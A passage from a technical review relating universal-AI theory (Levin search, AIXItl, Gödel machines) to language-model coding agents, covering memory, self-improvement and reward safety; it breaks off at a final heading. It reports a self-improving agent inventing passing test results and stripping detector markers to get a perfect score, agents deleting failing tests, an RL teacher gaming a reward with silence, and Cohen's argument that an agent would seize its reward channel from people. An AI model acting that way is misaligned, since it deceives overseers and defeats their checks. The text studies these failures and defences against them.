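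Hutter's condition explains how both findings can be true. The benchmark's score counts passed tests, so downloading the original program is worth the same whether or not the summary includes the rule. For a user who wants the rule followed, the download has a very different value in the history with the rule than in the one without it. The summary's ε can therefore be near zero for the benchmark score but large for the user.

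Keeping a full copy of the history on disk didn't solve the problem. Salle and colleagues saved one before each compaction and told the agent where it was, but no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell further, from 0.38 to about 0.24. Such a copy helps only if the agent reads it, and *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what compaction removed has little reason to look. Scaffolding could check the summary instead, but *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found only one agent that does this, Google's Gemini CLI.

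Deleting memories that seem useless carries the same risk. *MEMOIR* (2026) reports that in 64% to 84% of the operations it audited, pruning by estimated usefulness destroyed evidence that a later question required. A memory can go unused for ten sessions and then become essential. Hutter's condition requires a memory to preserve the value of future actions, and estimates based on past use are a poor guide to that value.

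A fixed-size memory can still retain earlier observations. *LAMB* (2026) replayed identical steps from a text-based household game and tested whether a simple classifier could tell from an agent's memory what it had seen at an earlier location. With one existing method, accuracy fell from 78% to 42% over eight further steps, where guessing would give 25%. With a fixed-size numerical memory that the system updates at each step, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. Eight steps is a short test, and the agent may not use the information that a classifier can recover.

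### Learning from one task to the next

Fixed weights alone don't violate the theory's conditions, because a frozen network can still adapt through its context. Over many tasks, however, the history outgrows the context, and the agent can use earlier lessons only if it has stored them.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a growing set of benchmarks for this ability, including sequences of issues from one software repository, and adds one made of machine-learning research tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares keeping the whole conversation, having the model maintain a notepad, and automatically retrieving the ten most relevant memories. It runs each system five times per task, possibly with the examples in different orders, and averages the results. These runs could also test the theory. If the order carries no information, an ideal Bayesian learner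 ends with the same beliefs whatever the order, so differences between the runs beyond sampling noise would measure how far a memory system is from the ideal.

*RPMem* (2026) stores what it learns about a user in parameters that it updates from session to session. On a test of remembering user information, it beat the better of two baselines, an empty context and the full history in context, by 6 to 20 points for each of five language models. An exact Bayesian predictor could never gain by replacing its full history with a condensed version. The models with the full history lacked no information, so the result contradicts the assumption that a model predicts nearly as well as its context allows, which concerns the second part of Suwandi's gap.

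Stored lessons can also be wrong. *Agent Memory* (2026) describes a long-running agent's store as a product of the agent's own activity, which the agent may summarise, link or rewrite as new evidence arrives. Hutter's and Suwandi's results concern what a memory omits and give no rule for how far a new observation should change an old note. NARS's measures of evidence are meant to solve that problem.

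## Tool use and limited time: universal search, checkers and self-rewriting agents

A coding agent can usually check a patch much faster than it can find one. In 1973, Leonid Levin published universal search, a general method for solving problems of this kind. It has a proved limit on its running time, which Solomonoff induction and AIXI lack.

### Searching by length and running time

Universal search tries every program but gives short programs more time than long ones. In phase i, it runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i − l) steps and checks whatever the program has produced. If nothing passes, the next phase allows twice as much time. No program is the beginning of another, so the fractions 2^(−l) add up to at most 1 over all programs, and phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

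A program that solves the problem in t steps succeeds in the first phase that allows it t steps. All the phases up to then take less than 4 · 2^l · t steps, plus the time for checking. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the bound without the small constant:

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

Here A is any solver, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, and T_A(x) and T_U(x) are the times A and universal search take to solve problem x. The factor 2^ℓ(A) depends only on the solver, so it is the same whether the problem involves a ten-line file or a million-line codebase.

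Suppose the best solver for some task is 30 bits long and needs one second. Universal search may then take 2³⁰ seconds, or about 34 years. Each bit removed from the solver's description halves that time, so if experience with similar tasks shortens the description by 20 bits, the search takes 2¹⁰ seconds, or about 17 minutes. One way to shorten the description is to give short names to pieces of code that past solutions often used.

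Thirty bits is less than four characters of text, and real solvers are much longer. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10^1000. A solver of about 3,300 bits, or ten short lines of code, is enough to cause a slowdown of 10^1000.

A language model changes which programs count as short. If it writes the right patch once in 1,000 attempts, the patch has an effective length of about 10 bits, however many characters it contains. A coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests and tries again therefore carries out a rough version of universal search, with the model's probabilities in place of program lengths.

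### AIXItl: a time limit and a proof

Schmidhuber points out that universal search does not work for an agent that collects rewards throughout its life, because testing a single way of behaving would take that whole life. AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, uses proofs instead of tests. It considers programs of at most l bits that need at most t steps per action. Along with each action, a program must output a claim about how much reward it will earn from then on.

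1. Before acting, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program's claims never exceed its expected reward under the universal mixture.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history and sets the claim of any program that exceeds t steps to zero.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

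AIXItl always acts on the highest claim made by any program that passes the first two stages, which is why Hutter can call it at least as intelligent as every such program. But it compares only provable claims, so it may choose a worse program over one that acts very well if only the worse program's claims can be proved. The programs must also be able to take over from each other. If one starts rewriting a module and another makes a higher claim halfway through, the second has to continue from a half-finished rewrite.

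Without the first stage, picking the highest claim would reward exaggeration. Coding agents that choose among their own patches by estimating how likely each is to work lack this protection, and Kaddour and colleagues found that they overestimate their success by a wide margin.

AIXItl is computable but far too slow to use. Each action takes on the order of 2^l · t, which is again 34 years if l is 30 and t is one second. The set-up takes even longer, because searching for proofs of P bits takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps. If P is 100, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 400 million years. A 100-bit proof is only about 13 characters long, which is too short to be useful. Hutter expects a direct implementation to work in toy environments at best.

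The prior can also take computing time into account. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives little weight to environments that are slow to compute. A simple version divides the usual weight of a program of length l bits, 2^(−l), by its running time. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps normally has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program that takes ten steps. After the division, the longer program has about 98 times the weight of the shorter one.

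According to Schmidhuber, the speed prior permits a computable strategy for near-optimal prediction. Its drawback is a bias toward environments that can be computed quickly. If an environment needs 2⁴⁰ steps, its weight falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰, which raises the upper bound on the mixture's total log loss by about 40 bits. A computable strategy can also be impractical to run. Achille and Soatto cite a result by Filan, Leike and Hutter that approximating a prior of this kind to within ε takes time that grows doubly exponentially in 1/ε.

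### Experience as saved time

Universal search runs ordinary programs, whereas a language model generates its reasoning by sampling one token after another. Achille and Soatto therefore need a measure of time that a lucky guess can't distort. Consider again the service that accepts a single 20-bit access code. One program tries all the codes, which takes up to about a million attempts. Another guesses the first 10 bits at random and tries every way of completing them. Its runs are 1,024 times shorter, but only one in 1,024 succeeds, so it has gained nothing. The proper time of a task captures this:

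τ = min[h] T(h) / ν(h)

The minimum ranges over all sequences of steps h that reach a solution, T(h) is the length of h, and ν(h) is the probability that the model generates h. Both programs have a proper time of 2²⁰. A deterministic search can find a solution within about 2τ steps by storing many partial sequences and always extending the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability.

If many different attempts can succeed, restarting after every interval of length t takes at most t / F(t) on average, where F(t) is the probability that one attempt succeeds within time t. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug within 10 minutes in 20% of attempts and within an hour in 50%. Restarting every 10 minutes then takes at most 50 minutes on average, while restarting every hour takes up to two hours. If nobody knows the best cut-off, a standard schedule of restarts achieves an average time within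 a logarithmic factor of the best cut-off's. These results assume that attempts are independent, but a model may well make the same mistake in all of them.

Letting each attempt run to its end can be much worse. If an attempt has even a tiny chance of never ending, the average time is infinite. Dividing each attempt's probability by its running time, as in the speed prior, would solve this too, but the model would then have to predict before each attempt how long it will take. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an optimal solver and needs a search procedure around it. In a coding agent, the scaffolding provides that procedure.

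Their central theorem says how much experience can help. Let ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h) be the number of bits that the solution h costs a model, and let ℓ(h | D) be the number it costs after the model has learned from data D. Then

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D)

The right-hand side measures the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share. For an ideal compressor, it becomes K(h) − K(h | D). It was 20 bits in the 34-year example. The proof only divides one proper time by the other, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge, so the theorem is only as informative as the definition of proper time. For a real model, the difference can be negative. For example, if training on an outdated library halves the probability of the right patch, the search takes twice as long.

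The formula treats a prompt the same way as training data. A hint that supplies 10 bits of the solution makes the search about 1,000 times faster. A complete plan removes the search, so the only time needed is the time to carry out the plan.

How much there is to learn depends on where the tasks come from. If a process q generates both the training data and the new task, the log speed-up is at most K(q), up to a constant. Tasks drawn from the universal prior itself are an extreme case, because a short program describes that prior. Past tasks then almost never help a solver that already weights programs by length. (The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs still had something to learn, because they started without that weighting.)

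Human text seems to be different. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next keeps growing with their length n, in proportion to n^β. Achille and Soatto extend the law to stretches of unequal length and derive

log(speed-up) = T^β − βT / n^(1−β)

for a solution of T tokens after training on n tokens. They put β at about 0.8 for natural language. For a 10,000-token solution, 100,000 training tokens would then already give about half of the greatest possible log speed-up. They call such figures a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, partly because the derivation assumes that the learner recognises every useful fact the first time it appears. The formula is a prediction that depends on the extended law, and they don't test it on a trained model.

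### When computing replaces learning

If a task has a checker, a solver with enough time needs no experience. In the 30-bit example, how much experience the solver needs depends on the deadline.

| Time allowed | Bits that experience must save |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 |
| 17 minutes | 20 |
| 1 day | about 14 |
| 34 years | 0 |

A million processors in parallel could finish the 34 years of search in about 18 minutes. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime, in which a model gets a perfect score by brute force without having learned anything that would help it with other tasks. Accuracy alone can't show whether this has happened, so they propose measuring success per unit of time or computation. They also suggest subtracting a penalty proportional to log τ from the reward during training.

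The argument shows what a perfect score requires, but a model may learn more than that. Even with a generous time budget, it may learn a great deal from its data, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text whether or not it will later need the knowledge. Achille and Soatto present the savant regime as a possible failure and give no example of a trained model that has reached it.

The theory assumes a checker that recognises a correct solution, so it deals only with the time needed to find one, not with accuracy. Achille and Soatto call this setting "admittedly narrow", because most real problems also require an agent to learn what counts as a good answer. For example, a user who asks for clearer documentation has no test for whether the result is clearer.

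When some solutions earn more reward than others, an agent also has to decide when to stop. Suppose each further attempt at a patch subtracts 0.05 from the reward and has a 0.2 probability of producing a patch worth 1, and otherwise produces nothing. If the agent already has a patch worth z, the expected gain from trying again, before the deduction, is 0.2 · (1 − z). This equals the deduction when z is 0.75, so the agent should try again only if its best patch is worth less than that. Achille and Soatto show that an agent can also compare such thresholds to choose which line of reasoning to extend, provided that its forecasts are correct and the outcomes are independent. An agent that overestimates its chance of success at 0.5 calculates a threshold of 0.9 and keeps trying even when it has a patch worth 0.8.

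### Tests and proof assistants as checkers

In the journal version of their paper, Achille and Soatto (2026) list code execution and proof checkers among the tools an agent can use while reasoning. Either can act as the theory's checker, but they differ in how often they accept a wrong answer.

A test suite checks a finite number of cases, so it can pass a wrong patch. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's candidate patches is right, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 11 will pass, and only one of them will be right. Generating more candidates doesn't improve the odds that a passing patch is right.

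A thorough search is also good at finding loopholes. If the right patch takes 30 bits to encode and deleting the failing test takes 10, universal search reaches the deletion about a million times sooner. This doesn't violate Levin's bound, which only guarantees a solution that passes the check. Protecting the test files closes this loophole, but the search will then find the next shortest one.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Unless the assistant has a bug, it rejects every wrong proof, however many the agent submits. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means.

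Theorem proving with a proof assistant is therefore the closest practical match to Achille and Soatto's setting, and it is their typical example. Even a model whose attempts usually fail can produce reliable proofs this way, because the proof assistant rejects every attempt that contains a mistake.

Blind search is impractical even with a reliable checker. Even 10³⁰ blind attempts at a whole proof cover only about 100 bits, or 13 characters. A model that writes a long proof in one attempt must therefore get nearly all the information in it from another source, most obviously past data.

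Testing the speed-up formula would require comparing the search times of models trained with and without the relevant mathematics, so a machine-checked proof alone is not a test of it. A proof's length also doesn't show how much insight went into it, because a proof assistant can check one lemma at a time. Suppose a proof consists of 100 lemmas, each requiring 20 bits of search, or about a million tries. Finding them all at once would take around 2²⁰⁰⁰ tries, but finding them one by one takes about 100 million. Someone or something still has to choose which lemmas to prove, and the checker can't tell a useful lemma from a true but irrelevant one. A system could therefore combine a few good ideas with a lot of brute-force search, and the finished proof would not show how much of each it used.

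### The Gödel machine: rewriting after a proof

Universal search and AIXItl keep the search procedure they start with, so they never get rid of the factor of 2^l. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine so that it can rewrite any part of its own software, including its search procedure. It runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. When the second program finds a rewrite and a proof that making it now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the current code, the machine makes the rewrite.

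Taking the first rewrite that qualifies may look short-sighted. But carrying on with the present code includes carrying on with the search, and so includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. A proof that it is better to switch now has to take all of these into account. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem: each rewrite is the best choice available to the machine, given its utility function and its initial way of searching for proofs, as long as the axioms are consistent. (If the axioms are consistent but misdescribe the environment, the machine can still prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.)

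Some useful rewrites should have short proofs. For example, making part of the proof search twice as fast is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber also imagines a Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl as its learning algorithm, in a world where the axioms imply that pressing a lever always gives a reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon AIXItl's enormous set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

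By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. In practice, search time limits the machine even more. Until its first rewrite, it looks for proofs with a version of universal search, which has the usual exponential slowdown, and it isn't guaranteed to find a useful rewrite during its lifetime.

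For a coding agent, the axioms would have to describe how a network with billions of weights responds to real repositories. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may make the agent perform worse in another. No one knows how to prove in advance that a tool will help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's theorem to a scheme for introspective self-improvement, but the extension needs an axiom system and a utility function supplied from outside, so the same difficulty remains.

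### The Darwin Gödel Machine: rewriting after a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues replace the proof with a test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, began with a simple coding agent that had a shell, a file editor and a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then went through 80 rounds of the following steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few successors.
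2. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its predecessor.

The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues mentioned earlier, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents used o3-mini to solve the Polyglot tasks.

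| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the tasks used in the search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. A drop like this is common when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores. Much of the improvement was still real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the best agent from the Polyglot run scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the first agent's 20.0%.

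The agents made changes that a human engineer might make. One change let the agent replace a specific string in a file, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best result. Zhang and colleagues note that stronger models can make some of this scaffolding unnecessary on current benchmarks, so the scores mainly show that the method worked with the models of the time.

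Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better coding agents are also better at improving coding agents. The system also improved less when it kept only the latest working agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own predecessors, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

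The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up the global optimality theorem. There is no proof that a change is better than continuing to search, or that it helps at all outside the benchmark. The system also can't rewrite all of itself, because the language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the program that maintains the archive and chooses which agent to modify.

A further experiment shows that an agent can get a perfect benchmark score without solving the problem. The agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues set the system to eliminate this, with a score from 0 to 2. Their detector looked for special markers that the scaffolding added to genuine tool calls, and they hid the detector's code from the agents. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2.0 by removing the markers,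 against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the agent still invented results.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If the utility function had been the detector's score, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers raises the score. Schmidhuber's theorem only protects against changes that lower the utility function, so it doesn't help when that function leaves out something the designers wanted.

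Statistical tests offer a compromise between proofs and raw scores. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting a change only when fresh evidence confirms an improvement on a stated measure, and limiting the risk of error over the whole series of changes. If a system tests 80 useless changes and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each, it has about a 98% chance of accepting at least one. Keeping the total risk at 5% means limiting the risk for each change to about 0.06%. By a standard calculation, detecting an improvement from 50% to 55% at that level, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 3,300 independent tasks for each version. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's, and stricter tests also require more resources and miss more real improvements.

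Fresh data become more important as an agent gains more freedom to change itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on validation data is not enough to show real improvement unless the range of versions the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. An agent that keeps widening this range will eventually reach versions that fit the validation tasks by chance, and a higher score will then be weak evidence of how well it handles the next repository.

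## Reward and safety results: which of them reach trained language models

AIXI maximises the reward it receives, whether or not that reward measures what its designers wanted. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can earn the same reward by deleting a failing test as by repairing the code. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of whatever delivers its reward and keep people away from it.

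### The reward-intervention argument

In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that its reward equals the number the camera sees. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model.

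The agent can test its models of reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and the agent then maximises the number the camera sees. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers, argues that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, because it could always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. If the agent won, people would have no energy left to live on.

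The table lists the argument's six premises, with a judgement on each for a model pretrained on text and then trained on short episodes.

| Premise | Does it hold for such a model? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Partly. It can reason about tests and graders, but training can produce good behaviour without any such hypothesis |
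| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Partly, and only within an episode |
| It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start | Plausibly for coding, but not for chess |
| Experiments that tell the two models apart cost little | No, if only the current short episode counts |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | Not in a closed test environment; unsettled for an agent with internet access |
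| A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control | Unsettled. Skill at coding doesn't establish it |

Cohen's chess example shows why the relative plausibility of the two models depends on the task. For a chess agent, "I get a reward for winning" is a very simple hypothesis, while the proximal alternative has to describe a planet with a computer that evaluates a simulated game. A coding agent, however, already needs a detailed model of computers and test runners, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on the test runner's report takes few extra bits.

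Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a coding agent completes 70% of its tasks, and could earn the reward on every task if the proximal model were true. If that model takes 10 bits more to specify than the distal one, its probability is about one in 1,000. An experiment that gives up the reward for one task is then worthwhile only if more than about 3,400 tasks remain. With a difference of 30 bits, the number rises to about 3.6 billion. An agent that cares only about the current task has no reason to run the experiment, and Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent.

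However, a model trained on short episodes can learn to game its tests without satisfying the six premises or deliberately experimenting. If it happens to tamper with the test runner in one attempt out of 10,000 and earns a reward, reinforcement learning makes tampering more likely, even if the model has no hypothesis about where rewards come from. But the argument predicts catastrophe only if the model tries to secure its reward after the episode ends, and this kind of learning gives it no reason to do so.

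Designers might also break a premise deliberately, for example by cancelling any reward that the agent gets by interfering with the camera. Cohen points out that a revised proximal model, "the number the camera sees unless someone cancels it", would still be viable, although enough such complications might make the model implausible. Cohen has also designed an agent that doesn't plan in the way the argument requires. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes design principles that can remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen nevertheless considers the danger large. The essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* assigns a probability to each premise and argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe exceeds 35%.

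### Reward as a goal and reward as a signal

AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that began work in 2026, plans to prove safety results for variants of AIXI, then adapt the methods to language-model agents and test them. The plan is based on its founders' belief that agents which keep learning by reinforcement over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The founders acknowledge that this claim needs to be stated more rigorously, and they are unsure what path the convergence would take or how close to AIXI the agents would get. For now, one founder relies on the weaker claim that AIXI is the simplest model that captures the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

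Greater power alone doesn't guarantee convergence to AIXI, since Self-AIXI has unlimited computation and doesn't always converge. The convergence claim also applies to agents that keep learning from reward, whereas most language-model agents have fixed weights and receive no reward once deployed.

A deeper objection is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, and they change it when the behaviour turns out badly. In AIXI's formalism, reward is just a quantity to maximise, and it need not convey what anyone wants. On this view, AIXI's disregard for its designers' intentions is unsurprising. Pretraining followed by short episodes has lasted because it lets people judge each reward fairly easily and makes the results fairly predictable. Developers would lengthen the episodes only if reward still worked as a signal.

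This is a good reason not to treat AIXI as a forecast of whatever developers build next, but it is less reassuring about failures that developers can't see. If a policy earns high rewards by deceiving its graders, the developers see the same misleading scores that the training algorithm uses, so they have no reason to change the reward.

Alex Turner has made the related objection that training selects policies that earned reward in the past, and that such a policy need not pursue reward or even represent it. Asked about this in an interview, Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal while acting. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it may be able to interfere with that observation.

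The reply partly applies to a coding agent, which treats the line "all tests passed" as evidence of success and can edit the tests. Unlike the agent with the camera, it has also learned from human text what tests are for, so it may strongly prefer the distal reading, in which the goal is working code. Experiments are needed to determine how strong that preference is and whether it persists through reinforcement learning on test results.

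### Staying close to an imitator of people

Developers already limit how far reinforcement learning can move a language model. They penalise the KL divergence from the trained policy to the original model. This divergence is the log-ratio between the probabilities the two give to an action, averaged over the trained policy's actions. If the trained policy always takes an action, the divergence is about 10 bits when the original model would take that action once in 1,000 times, and infinite when the original model gives it no probability at all.

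Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection is unreliable when the original model only imitates people whose behaviour we trust. Suppose programmers never delete a failing test, and a model trained on their work gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The model is an excellent imitator by the usual measure, with an extra log loss of only 0.0014 bits on this choice. But a policy that always deletes the test has a divergence of less than 10 bits from the model and an infinite divergence from the programmers.

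Their main theorem is about a Solomonoff mixture ξ that has observed people's actions and predicts what they would do next. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first repository written in a new programming language. When E happens, then for any value v below the highest achievable expected utility, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies, in bits,

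KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

where h is the history so far and d is a constant. The proof goes as follows:

1. For every program that predicts people's actions, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to pursuing U.
2. The switch adds a limited number of bits, so the second program has a limited disadvantage in prior weight.
3. Until E happens, the two programs predict equally well, so no amount of human data changes their relative weight. (The dogmatic prior survives an entire library of evidence for the same reason.)
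4. When E happens, the mixture therefore still gives the switch some probability. The policy pays for the switch once and can then pursue U for the rest of its life.

Suppose the switch requires 80 bits of divergence. Even a limit of 0.01 bits per token allows 100 bits over a session of 10,000 tokens, which is enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

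More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and it does so extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning played a teacher. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the teacher could depart from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) in total.

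With the larger budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent conversation has room for many such replies. The teacher used most of its budget early on to establish the silence, after which Mixtral's tendency to continue a pattern meant that staying silent used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages made up an even larger share of its turns. The smaller budget produced a weaker version of the same behaviour. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the larger-budget policy's 89% of the time.

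A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an imitator can leave enough probability on a simple pattern unlike human behaviour for reinforcement learning to exploit. The theorem also relies on policies being simple because they maximise reward, but the experiment doesn't show this, since silence is simple in itself. No one has shown that language models weight programs by length either, so we can't use the formula to set a safe budget for a real model.

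Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give deleting the test probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, the pessimistic imitator uses 0%, and the KL penalty then rules out deletion. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. As long as the set includes the true model, a policy that stays within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator also stays within that budget of the trusted person. However, the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

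### Flawed rewards in practice

The silent teacher exploited a crude measure but did not tamper with the measuring process. In a 2025 case closer to the paper in front of the camera, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

Both cases confirm that optimising a score can produce behaviour the designers didn't want, despite a KL limit in one experiment and explicit instructions in the other. They don't confirm the premises about planning, because neither required an agent to compare hypotheses about the source of its reward or to protect its score from later correction. The teacher learned to stay silent by trial and error in short episodes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine selected versions of its agent largely by their scores.

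The lack of such evidence doesn't count strongly against the argument either. Cohen doubts that a milder version of the argument applies to less capable agents, because if an agent did anything alarming before it could defeat people, they would shut it down and it would lose future reward. If so, there would be little warning before the catastrophic behaviour, and experiments on current agents can test only the argument's individual premises.

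For example, an experimenter could vary how many coding tasks count towards one total reward, and record how often the model deliberately makes the test report and the code disagree in an early task. If the premises about hypotheses and experiments begin to hold as episodes get longer, the model should do this more often and use what it learns in later tasks.

### Golden Handcuffs: a pessimistic AIXI with a mentor

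Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design a variant of AIXI that is wary of anything new. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little more to gain and a great deal to lose. It also has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted policies. At each step t:

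1. If the agent's highest expected reward, as a discounted average over the future, is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from it.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If L is 999 and the agent assigns probability p to receiving −999 forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − 1,000p. A probability of one in 500 is therefore enough to bring in a mentor.

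New situations trigger this rule because the universal mixture includes worlds in which the reward falls to −L as soon as some event E happens. Experience can't rule those worlds out until E happens, and they have more weight when E is simpler to describe. The same mechanism underlies dogmatic priors, but here it is useful.

The safety theorem applies to any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. If K(E) is the length of the shortest such program and

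L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a constant C that depends on the universal computer, then the agent never brings about E on its own initiative until a mentor has done so. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L has to be about a billion. If recognising the deletion of a customer database takes 200 bits including the constant, L has to be about 10⁶⁰. A higher L also demands more precedents. At 1,000 times the required value, E must have happened at least 36 times before the agent will cause it without a mentor.

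Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that the share of time a mentor controls it tends to zero. Both can take a very long time. With γ at 0.99, the schedule puts a mentor in control about 93% of the time around step 1,000, 70% around step one million and 26% around step one billion. If L is 999, there is one mentor, and the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the bound on the agent's shortfall is too loose to guarantee anything until about 2 × 10²³ steps. The agent may do well much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

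The guarantees assume that the true environment has positive prior weight and never gives a negative reward. They also require mentors who can find a safe action in any situation the agent leaves them in, although the mentors don't have to recognise every dangerous action. The agent treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may forgo a beneficial result that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

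Open-mindedness about new events can lead an imitator to take actions that people would never take, but it makes a Golden Handcuffs agent cautious, because the agent allows for disasters that have never happened. A language model trained on text may not have either kind of open-mindedness to the degree the theories require. Coding agents also tend to overestimate their chance of success, so an agent that called a mentor only when it predicted a poor result would often fail to call one when it should.

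### Deferring with an approximate predictor

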